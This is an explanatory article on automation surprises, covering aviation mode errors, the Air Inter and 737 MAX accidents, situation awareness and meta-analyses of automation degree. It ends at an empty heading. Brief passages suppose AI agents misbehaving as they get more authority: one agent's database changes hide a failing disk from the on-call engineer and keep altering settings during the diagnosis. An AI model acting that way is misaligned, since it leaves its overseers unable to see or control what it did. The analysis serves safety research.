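# How operators diagnose failing systems when automation surprises them, from cockpits to AI agents

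## What an automation surprise is and what it asks of the operator

An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, by an automated system that its human supervisor did not expect. The term comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s, when pilots of highly computerised aircraft sometimes found them climbing through the altitude where they were expected to level off, or flying level past the point where they were expected to descend. Similar surprises occur in hospitals, power plants and the large computer systems behind banks and websites, where software restarts and reconfigures other software without a human command. The operator then has to work out, often within minutes, what is wrong with the system and what the automation has been doing to it.

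The operator is the person responsible for a running system. In software, this is usually an on-call engineer, who gets the alert, at any hour, when a live service fails. An incident is an unplanned disruption or loss of service that people must respond to. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that pursues a task by calling tools, such as running commands or changing settings. During an incident, an agent may be helping to diagnose the problem or causing it.

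### The questions pilots asked

The definition goes back to a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings, *Automation surprises* (1997). *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) restates it, describing crews "surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system", the computers that fly the aircraft on the crew's instructions. Inaction counts because an aircraft that keeps flying as before can startle its crew as much as one that turns.

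Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They summarized much of what they learned as questions, which paraphrased what people had told them and extended an earlier list by the researcher Earl Wiener. The best known is "What is it doing now?" Pilots also wanted to know what the automation would do next, why it had done what it did, how to make it stop, and "How did I get into this mode?" (A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system interprets inputs and what it will do next.) These questions are all about the automation rather than a broken part, but a pilot who cannot answer them will have trouble telling whether anything has broken.

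A car's adaptive cruise control shows the pattern. Suppose a driver sets it to 110 km/h on a motorway and then comes up behind a lorry doing 80. The system detects the lorry by radar, slows the car and follows. Twenty minutes later the driver turns off onto an exit ramp. The radar no longer detects a vehicle ahead, so the car accelerates towards 110 on a bend.

The driver's beliefs stopped matching what the system would do at some point during those twenty minutes on the motorway, but the surprise came on the ramp. Woods and Sarter found the same delay in cockpits. Such a mismatch tends to arise when automation acts without a new instruction, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and its displays give weak feedback. Crews generally noticed the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, rather than from the displays, and by then some of the time for recovery had passed.

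### Whose failure is it?

Nothing in the car malfunctioned. Woods and Sarter classify the surprise as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. The driver forgot the 110, but the system also kept a twenty-minute-old instruction in force and did little to remind the driver of it. Woods and Sarter reject two other explanations, both offered after accidents. Designers said that the system "performed as designed" and the crew had crashed a trouble-free aircraft, while critics blamed too much automation.

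A later paper on the flight deck, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, also separates cases in which automation fails from cases in which it performs as designed and a safety event still follows. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods describe one way the second kind can happen, which they trace to warnings more than 70 years old about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine takes an action that fits its internal model of the world, but it cannot detect when that model doesn't match the world. The cruise control, for example, acts on a model that includes an open road ahead but not the bend.

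Researchers still disagree about how to explain the human part of the breakdown. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two approaches. One judges the individual mind against a norm, such as what the pilot should have known or noticed. The other treats understanding as something that people and their instruments build together. After a bad diagnosis, an investigator using the first approach examines one pilot's thinking, while an investigator using the second examines how information passed between the two pilots, their displays and the flight computers. Woods and Sarter are clearly closer to the second approach. Their best argument is that the errors can be predicted from the design of the equipment, which would be strange if individual carelessness caused them.

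Most automation surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter report that the coordination problems show up directly in full simulations of a flight. In ordinary flying, these problems occur occasionally and usually have no significant consequences, but they contribute substantially to a small number of accidents. The worst cases often follow a course that Woods and Sarter call "going sour", in which a minor event, recoverable in principle, becomes serious through a series of small errors by the crew and the automation together. The crew has to pick out the crucial piece of information from everything else on the panel without knowing the outcome, so it is harder to spot than it seems to reviewers who ask afterwards how anyone could have missed it.

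### Supervisory control

Supervisory control makes these surprises possible. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". The machine does the moment-to-moment work, while the person starts it, watches it, and takes over when necessary.

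In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The driver plans by deciding that this stretch of motorway suits cruise control, programs the system by setting the speed to 110, and then spends nearly all the remaining time monitoring it. Any diagnosis and intervention happen in a rush on the ramp, and the driver learns to switch the system off before the next exit.

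The list places diagnosis before intervention, but in real trouble a sensible driver on the ramp brakes first and looks for the cause afterwards. The list also wrongly suggests that supervision is just what remains of driving once a machine has taken the tedious parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Watching a machine hold a speed is a different task from holding a speed, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

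### Situation awareness

A supervisor who takes over needs situation awareness, the standard term for knowing what is going on. In the late 1980s, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the state of the system, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next.

The driver on the ramp could have failed at any of these levels. The driver may never have looked at the 110 on the dashboard, or may have seen it without understanding that only the lorry was keeping the car slow. Or the driver may have understood this but not thought ahead to when the lorry would be out of the way. Only projection would have prevented the surprise, and projection depends on the other two levels. This is why an operator can truthfully say both that the information was on the screen and that they did not expect the event.

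Supervisory control also gives the operator a second thing to keep track of. The driver has to follow both the car and the cruise control, and can know the car's exact speed without knowing which setting is producing it. An operator who loses track of the system's state while watching automation work is said to be out of the loop.

### Stages, levels and degree of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues classify automation by which of four stages of a task the machine performs: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the radar measures the distance to the lorry ahead, a computer works out how fast the gap is closing and then selects a lower speed, and the brakes and engine produce that speed.

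The level of automation is how much authority the machine has at each stage. When deciding what to do, a car at a low level might offer the driver several options. At a higher level it would choose one and carry it out unless the driver objected, and at the highest level it would act without consulting the driver. Levels can differ between stages, so a car may analyse the traffic with no human help but leave every decision to the driver.

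The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, and it depends on both stage and level. A system has a higher degree if it has more authority within the same stage, extends to a later stage, or both. The systems below are listed from lowest to highest degree.

| System in the car | Acquires information | Analyses it | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance readout | Machine | Driver | Driver | Driver |
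| Collision warning | Machine | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| Braking adviser | Machine | Machine | Machine suggests, driver decides | Driver |
| Adaptive cruise control | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The ranking gives only an order, so nobody can use it to say that adaptive cruise control is twice as automated as a collision warning. Some pairs can't be ranked because the scheme has no way to weigh stage against level. For example, it can't rank a car whose automation has great authority at an early stage against one whose automation has slight authority at a late stage.

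For someone facing a surprise, the right-hand columns of the table matter most. A collision warning can be wrong, or can stay silent when it should sound, but it cannot accelerate the car on a bend. And a driver who did the braking knows that the car braked. Once the machine chooses and carries out actions by itself, it builds up a history that the operator took no part in and may have to recover later. (Whether people perform better or worse as the degree rises is a separate, experimental question.)

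In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models like this scheme, which rest on theories of how humans process information, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions have matched real-life observations frustratingly poorly. They want research to move out of constrained, artificial settings. Their criticism is a good reason to be wary of using the scheme to predict what a control-room crew will do. The scheme is still useful for describing what a machine has the authority to do, which is how it is used here.

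### The operator's three jobs

The car on the ramp had no fault. The operator's task is harder when the automation is compensating for a real one. Suppose one of the car's brakes starts to stick. The cruise control adds engine power to overcome the drag, so the speedometer stays at 110 for half an hour and shows no sign of trouble. Then the road climbs, the engine reaches full power, and the car slows in the fast lane.

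By then the system is degraded, meaning that it is still running with part of its function impaired, and the automation has hidden the impairment by compensating for it well. Woods and Sarter describe how, when ice or engine trouble makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the automation compensates silently until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. They point out that a human co-pilot would have mentioned the growing effort.

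The driver now has three jobs. One is to keep the car safe by cancelling the cruise control, leaving the fast lane and stopping somewhere sensible. Engineers call this mitigation, which means limiting harm or restoring service whether or not anyone knows the cause. Another is diagnosis, or finding the fault. The engine could be failing, the hill could be steeper than it looks, or a brake could be dragging. The third is to find out what the automation did. Here, the driver has to learn that the cruise control had been adding power for half an hour and check whether it will do so again.

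Schreckenghost and Malin (1993), in *User as intelligent agent*, make much the same distinction between the last two jobs. In the monitoring systems they describe, a person and an intelligent program jointly manage faults in a process, and the person also supervises the program. The abstract of *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* shows how much that supervision involves. A flight crew should understand the automation's state, its current targets and its limits, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. These all concern the present, but the driver with the sticking brake also needs to know what happened earlier, because the steady speed over the last half hour looks like evidence of a healthy car until the driver knows what was holding it steady.

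The jobs can interfere with each other. Cancelling the cruise control makes the car safer but also stops the behaviour that the driver would need to observe. The operator also cannot tell at first which jobs need doing. On the ramp there was no fault to find, but a driver whose car has just surged forward does not know that, because a stuck accelerator would feel much the same.

Aviation records contain examples of trouble with all three. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of seminar slides, summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems could counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover. Ambiguous cues and floods of alerts hampered diagnosis. Changes in the automation's configuration could stay hidden, and crews could be unsure who or what had authority over which function. The eighteen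 events show that these difficulties occur, but not how often they occur across ordinary flights.

According to the same re-analysis, misbehaving automation can speed events up, and the trouble can occur in busy phases of flight, when the crew has less time than expected to diagnose it. Woods and Sarter had earlier described an "escalation principle": the greater the trouble in the underlying process, the more information people must gather, exchange and interpret to cope with it. If the automation is hard to query or redirect, that extra work falls on operators when they have the least attention to spare.

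Woods expects the same of AI agents, arguing that software will misbehave as people delegate more authority to it, and that greater capability makes the consequences larger. This is an extrapolation from cockpits and other older systems, but the three jobs carry over fairly easily. For example, an on-call engineer might find an online shop's checkout failing an hour after an AI agent began adjusting the database. The engineer may be able to restore the checkout by switching to a spare copy, without knowing the cause. A disk may have been failing all along, the agent's changes may have slowed the database, or those changes may have hidden the failing disk until the agent had nothing left to adjust. To tell which, the engineer has to know what the agent changed and when. If the agent is still running, it may change the settings again while the engineer is reading them.

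## How a gap opens between the automation and its operator

The crew of a Boeing 737-300 had programmed their aircraft to start descending automatically at a calculated point. A controller had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did, but didn't change the cruising altitude stored in the flight management system, the computer that flies the planned route. The autopilot, automatic throttle and programmed descent mode were all on, but the aircraft flew past the descent point without starting down. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why. When they finally started down, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The descent set off an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft reached its speed limit.

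A pilot described this incident in a survey that Sarter and Woods reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). They later described the sequence that such incidents follow. It starts with a trigger, in this case an entry that nobody updated, which leaves the crew with a false belief about what the automation is set to do. The crew notice nothing on the displays that corrects this belief, so they discover the error only when the machine does something unexpected, as happened on the exit ramp.

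The time left for recovery is the time between that discovery and any harm that follows. The wrong altitude had been in the computer since the aircraft levelled off, and correcting it then would have taken a few keystrokes. Past the descent point, an airliner that stays level at a ground speed of 400 knots gets about 2,100 feet further above an ordinary three-degree descent path every minute. Late discovery therefore leaves the crew with more to correct and less time to do it, and they have to spend some of that time finding out what went wrong.

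### Mode errors and uncommanded mode changes

The gap often begins with a mode error, which Woods and Sarter define as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an example. The error occurs only when a person has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes.

Researchers first studied mode errors on word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until somebody presses a key. Cockpit automation also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when staying in the present mode would be unsafe. If a 737-300 pilot commands a climb too steep for the aircraft to hold its speed, the system drops the commanded climb rate as the speed leaves its target range and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then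 change dramatically without further input from the pilot. This was the most common type of mode change among the survey's 28 reports of uncommanded changes.

Sarter and Woods describe a worse case, the crash of an Airbus at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent" without realising it. In this mode, the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. Pilots could enter the mode deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one activated the mode even if the pilot didn't pull the knob. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within that range, and so had no reason to watch for a mode change. The crew discovered the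 problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### The three conditions

The three conditions behind the cruise control surprise also apply in the cockpit: the automation acts without a new instruction, the user's mental model (a working idea of how the machine behaves) has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when all three occur together.

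Each condition removes a chance to catch the mismatch. Pilots will probably watch for the result of a button they have just pressed, but they have no particular reason to look for a change they didn't command. A pilot with a good mental model could still predict the change, and a good display could reveal it to one who hadn't. The conditions also make each other worse. Sarter and Woods point out that poor feedback keeps pilots from learning that their mental model is wrong, and the situations that would expose the error are rare.

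Feedback in these cockpits was weak even though the main flight display showed the active modes as short labels. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data from what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. One pilot told them that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it."

### What pilots knew about their automation

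Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Pilots who had surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so the replies are weak evidence of how often surprises happen. The replies and Sarter's observations of ten crews training for the 737-300 gave the researchers a list of weak points to test. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in late sessions they struggled with complicated or new situations.

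Sarter and Woods then put twenty pilots through a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours of experience with highly automated airliners, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as co-pilot and controller. The flight included tasks, failures and questions aimed at the weak points found in the earlier studies.

Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than fourteen fell short on each of seven other tasks, including abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again. When asked just before takeoff how they would stop, sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting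 it. Of the four who did, one thought this step was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

The pilots described this procedure but did not carry it out. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might work. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots would do this in a real emergency, because a pilot who doesn't know the levers will move has no reason to hold them.

The experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct path down to the runway, when pilots were at about 3,000 feet on the final descent. A normal descent from that height takes about four minutes. The glideslope indicator disappeared from a display that the pilots were looking at directly. Some took several minutes to notice, although nobody timed them precisely.

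The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. Some pilots seemed to discover gaps in their knowledge only when they used the simulator, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These figures show that a pilot can operate the system competently every day without being able to predict what it will do in an unusual case. They don't measure how often pilots get into trouble in ordinary flying, because they come from twenty pilots on one type of aircraft, in a flight designed around suspected weak points.

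A later, larger study found the same kind of gap. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprises in which the automation was working properly, and asked them for as many explanations as they could think of. The researchers could use 178 of the questionnaires. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

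| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It was already capturing the old altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49% |
| Did not turn after takeoff when told to | It holds the takeoff track until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
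| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a break in the flight plan, so it kept its last heading | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits on a programmed descent | The result depended on calculations that the pilot could not see | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues say pilots can work out the answer in the top row from what they already know about flying, because a pilot flying manually would also overshoot the beam when approaching it at that angle. The bottom two rows require knowledge of how the flight management computer stores and uses data. Rank, years of flying and flight hours made no measurable difference to the scores. The questionnaire may understate what pilots know, because blank answers counted as wrong and some situations didn't apply to the aircraft a pilot was currently flying. It may also overstate what they could work out in flight, because nobody had to answer while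 flying an aircraft.

### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a hurried change of plan. The crew had intended to approach the runway from one end and circle to land from the other. The controller instead cleared them for an approach using a radio beacon, but the aircraft's altitude and speed ruled out flying it directly. When the controller warned that their original plan would mean a delay, the crew chose the full beacon approach, then accepted radar guidance that shortened it.

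The pilots started the final descent from 5,000 feet. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis by the German research group RVS, puts the rate of descent at 3,300 feet a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 800. The aircraft struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, at a point where it should have been at about 4,300.

The number 3.3 may explain the difference. The approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet a minute, that angle gives a descent of about 850 feet a minute (14,700 × tan 3.3°). But the pilots could also command a descent as a vertical speed. In that mode, a setting of 3.3 would mean 3,300 feet a minute, which is a slope of nearly 13 degrees at the same ground speed.

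Sarter and Woods describe this trap in an automated airliner of the period. Pilots entered both kinds of target through the same display, and the active mode determined which kind the number set. On the display, "two-point-five degrees" looked almost the same as "two thousand five hundred feet", though the two are hard to confuse when spoken aloud.

Nobody has established that this is what happened at Strasbourg. *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, a set of course slides by Adenot and Nehme, lists it among three main hypotheses. The captain may have meant to command an angle and forgotten to change the mode, or may have wanted vertical speed but dialled 3.3 out of habit, because that figure had come up in the approach briefing. The third hypothesis is that the captain did change the mode, in which case the steep descent would need another explanation. The official commission examined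 both commanded and uncommanded flight paths, and reconstructed only a "most probable scenario". According to RVS, the investigation reached no definitive explanation of the descent rate.

In a passage quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, the commission still concluded that the design of the controls could have contributed to the accident, "notwithstanding the possibility of a FCU failure". The FCU, or flight control unit, is the panel on which pilots set these targets. This criticism seems reasonable, since a display that makes 850 and 3,300 feet a minute look alike is dangerous whether or not it caused this crash.

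If the number was the cause, the three conditions fit only in part. Feedback was weak, and only 162 of the captain's 8,806 flight hours were on the A320. But the automation was following an instruction the captain had just given, although it interpreted the number differently than the captain intended. The crew may also never have reached the stage of discovery, and so may not have been surprised. At 3,300 feet a minute, the fall from 5,000 feet to 2,620 takes about 43 seconds. It was dark, the crew were flying on instruments, and Adenot and Nehme note that the cockpit transcripts suggest more concern with heading than with altitude or speed.

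Seven weeks earlier, the captain had overridden the autopilot on another A320 when the aircraft steepened its descent to 5,000 feet a minute while levelling off. The airline and the manufacturer never explained the event, so the cause could have been either a fault in the aircraft or a gap in the captain's understanding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The three conditions fit the two 737 MAX accidents more closely, though in these a component really had failed. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at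 the tail, to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the following March, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

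MCAS acted without any instruction from the pilots, while they were flying by hand with the autopilot off. Before the first accident, Boeing's manuals did not describe MCAS by name, so pilots' mental models could omit the system entirely. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake, the warning for an imminent stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Feedback was still weak in Woods and Sarter's sense, because none of these signals showed the crew that software was moving the stabiliser in response to a bad reading.

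These flights also show that operators can notice odd behaviour without knowing its cause. The Lion Air crew clearly knew that something was pushing the nose down, since they kept bringing it back up. They still had to find the cause while flying the aircraft, which is difficult in itself.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input, counter it with the normal controls and no exceptional skill, and act immediately to reduce the force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that they would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

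To test pilots' responses, Boeing made the stabiliser in a simulator move as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots faced no shaking control column or disagreeing instruments. Boeing then classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and that class determined how much protection the design needed. In effect, the safeguards depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had tested only without these warnings. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights with the sensor fault, including the flight before the Lion Air accident, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews faced.

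On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but that left the stabiliser in the nose-down position MCAS had moved it to, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two short nose-up adjustments, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

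### One person's lapse or a failure of coordination?

Both sides of the dispute over explanation can cite the Lion Air flights. One side can argue that because one crew coped and the next did not, the difference may lie in what each crew noticed and knew. The other can reply that the crew that coped needed several activations and an experiment to do so, and a designer cannot count on every crew doing the same.

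*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which Dekker co-wrote, tried to test the two explanations against each other. In the individual account, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people come to trust reliable automation too much, pay less attention to it, and so lose situation awareness. In the rival account, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots keep fitting what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large and they have to rethink.

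The researchers surveyed 200 airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. Of those who said how they became aware of it, 89% had noticed it themselves, and an alerting system had warned only 7%. Among the 180, 59% said their trust in the automation had not changed. Only 12% blamed excessive trust, and only 8% blamed poor situation awareness. The researchers conclude that the second account fits better.

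That is weaker support than it sounds, because pilots may be poor judges of their own complacency, and an inattentive pilot can still be the first to notice when the aircraft does something strange. Pilots most often gave a system malfunction as the cause (63%). The researchers counted this as a lack of understanding because aviation systems are very reliable. They may be right in most cases, but the pilots reported a malfunction.

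The results from Mauro and colleagues are better evidence for the coordination view. Airline pilots from the same discussion sessions, with similar training, did well or badly depending on which part of the automation they had to explain, and experience made no measurable difference. That fits Woods and Sarter's argument that the errors are predictable from the equipment's design. But the design explains where people are likely to make errors better than it explains who will make them. On every question except the easiest, some pilots understood the automation and others didn't, and nothing the researchers measured explained the difference.

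Those who reject the individual account disagree about how far beyond the pilot to look. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* makes a similar argument from aviation cases in which the interface gave crews an incomplete or wrong picture. It says crews should know, among other things, whether the automation's data are valid, which is what the MAX crews needed to know about the sensor. Dekker looks beyond the interface to culture and legacy systems. In the accident he analyses, the pilots had no training, written guidance or documentation that could have prepared them for the surprise. It makes little sense to fault pilots for being unaware of something nobody had described to them, and the same applies to the Lion Air crew.

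Woods and Sarter also warn against blaming the designers. Replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" makes no progress, they argue, because accidents have several contributors and none is sufficient alone. The MAX accidents required a bad sensor, software that repeatedly acted on its readings, and crews who did not regain control in time. The flight before the Lion Air accident had the same sensor and software problems, but the crew regained control and everyone survived.

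## How more automation affects awareness and takeover

The Lion Air pilots were already flying by hand when the trouble started. An operator who has lost track of a system after watching it work for an hour is at a greater disadvantage, because they have to find out what state it is in before taking over. Researchers largely agree on how this happens but disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether automating more of a task makes the problem worse for trained professionals or mainly for the students who take part in most of the experiments.

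### How operators fall out of the loop

Suppose an on-call engineer used to move web traffic between servers by hand. The engineer read the load on each server, decided which one could take more, made the change and watched the graphs to see whether it had worked. Then the company installed software that does all of this. The graphs are still on the screen, but the engineer looks at them less often.

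The engineer also reads the numbers more passively, because a number that feeds into no decision is easy to forget. People remember things they produced themselves better than things they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Automation also changes the feedback the engineer gets. An engineer who moves traffic to a server and sees it slow down learns that the server is weak. If software makes the move and reverses it a few seconds later, the graph may show nothing unusual.

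Researchers call reduced monitoring of reliable automation "complacency", though the behaviour is partly reasonable. Companies buy automation to free people's attention, which other work soon takes up, and checking a machine that has been right a thousand times rarely reveals a problem. With less monitoring, people often miss the first failure of a reliable system, but they get better at catching later ones.

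Operators' attention can drift even when they have no other work to do. A review of aviation automation by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes Casner and Schooler's simulator study of 18 airline pilots. On flights without emergencies or other anomalies, 21% of the thoughts that pilots reported were unrelated to the task, a higher share than on flights where something went wrong.

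People may not realise that they have become less aware. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They were also slower to recognise hazards than people driving manually. This is another reason to be wary of surveys that ask pilots why automation surprised them.

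All of this can happen within a single session to people whose skills are intact. The loss of skill over years is a separate problem.

### An experiment with five levels of control

Endsley and Kiris demonstrated the effect in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions, until it failed and they had to decide without it. MITRE's review reproduces a chart from the experiment listing the five conditions they worked under before the failure.

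| Condition | Who made the decision |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without advice |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation |
| Consensual AI | The system, if the person agreed |
| Monitored AI | The system, unless the person objected |
| Full automation | The system, without consulting the person |

People had lower situation awareness under the more automated conditions, and those who had given up more control took longer to decide after the expert system failed. They did not report a lighter workload.

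Participants using automation knew the basic facts of the situation about as well as those working manually, but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought passive processing was the most likely cause, since people who had stopped looking would have missed the facts too. This is good evidence about one mechanism in one short task, but it doesn't show that reduced monitoring is harmless elsewhere, because these participants had no second task to distract them.

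Endsley and Kiris suggested intermediate levels of control, which would keep people involved while still helping them. Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to settle the question on their own.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that a higher degree of automation will improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but leave people less aware of the system and worse at coping when the automation fails.

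The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe its method in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had carried out the meta-analysis with another researcher. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with fully manual work at zero, and by outcomes such as how well people performed. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

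The researchers then measured how well the two rankings matched, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. The four car systems described earlier, from the distance readout up to adaptive cruise control, can show how it works. Suppose each system fails, the drivers carry on without it, and they score 90, 70, 80 and 60 for safe driving, in order of increasing automation. Four systems make six pairs. In five pairs, the more automated system goes with the lower score. In one pair, the collision warning and the braking adviser, it goes with the higher score. Tau is the number of pairs in which the two rankings agree, minus the number in which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs:

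(1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67

A tau of +1 would mean that scores improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that they worsened with every step. A value near zero means no consistent relationship. Tied ranks require an adjusted formula. For example, if only the cruise control drivers had done significantly worse, the other three groups would share a rank, and tau would be −0.71.

The table shows the average tau across the experiments that measured each outcome.

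| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.509 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +.291 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefits in routine work is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. Routine performance got worse with more automation in only one of the 16 experiments, and three found no relationship. Manual performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and three found no relationship. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, was unaffected in four and improved in two.

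The significance tests were also lenient because they were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The results for manual performance (p = .031) and situation awareness (p = .049) just passed the usual threshold of .05. Two-tailed tests would double those p-values, putting both above the threshold. A one-tailed test is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, as this one does, but two of the experiments on awareness found an effect in the opposite direction.

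### The boundary between analysis and choice

For designers, the most useful finding is that operators seem to become much more vulnerable when automation takes over some or all of the choice of action. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action. Their average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a failure. This fits the generation effect, because someone who has to choose an action must think about the situation in a way that someone approving or watching a choice may not. The researchers advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without harm.

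The advice is plausible, but the figure of −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with taus of −.816 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The team also looked for the boundary after seeing the results, along with several other possible explanations, such as participants' experience and the number of tasks. None of these other factors made a detectable difference. When researchers try several explanations on 18 experiments, one may stand out by chance.

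Ranks also discard the size of an effect, so a designer cannot tell from an average tau of −.337 whether another step of automation will delay an operator by half a second or five minutes. An experiment with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference gives it the most extreme score. A small experiment may also miss a real difference and record a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The meta-analysis could therefore have overstated or understated the effect.

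### Do professionals show the same pattern?

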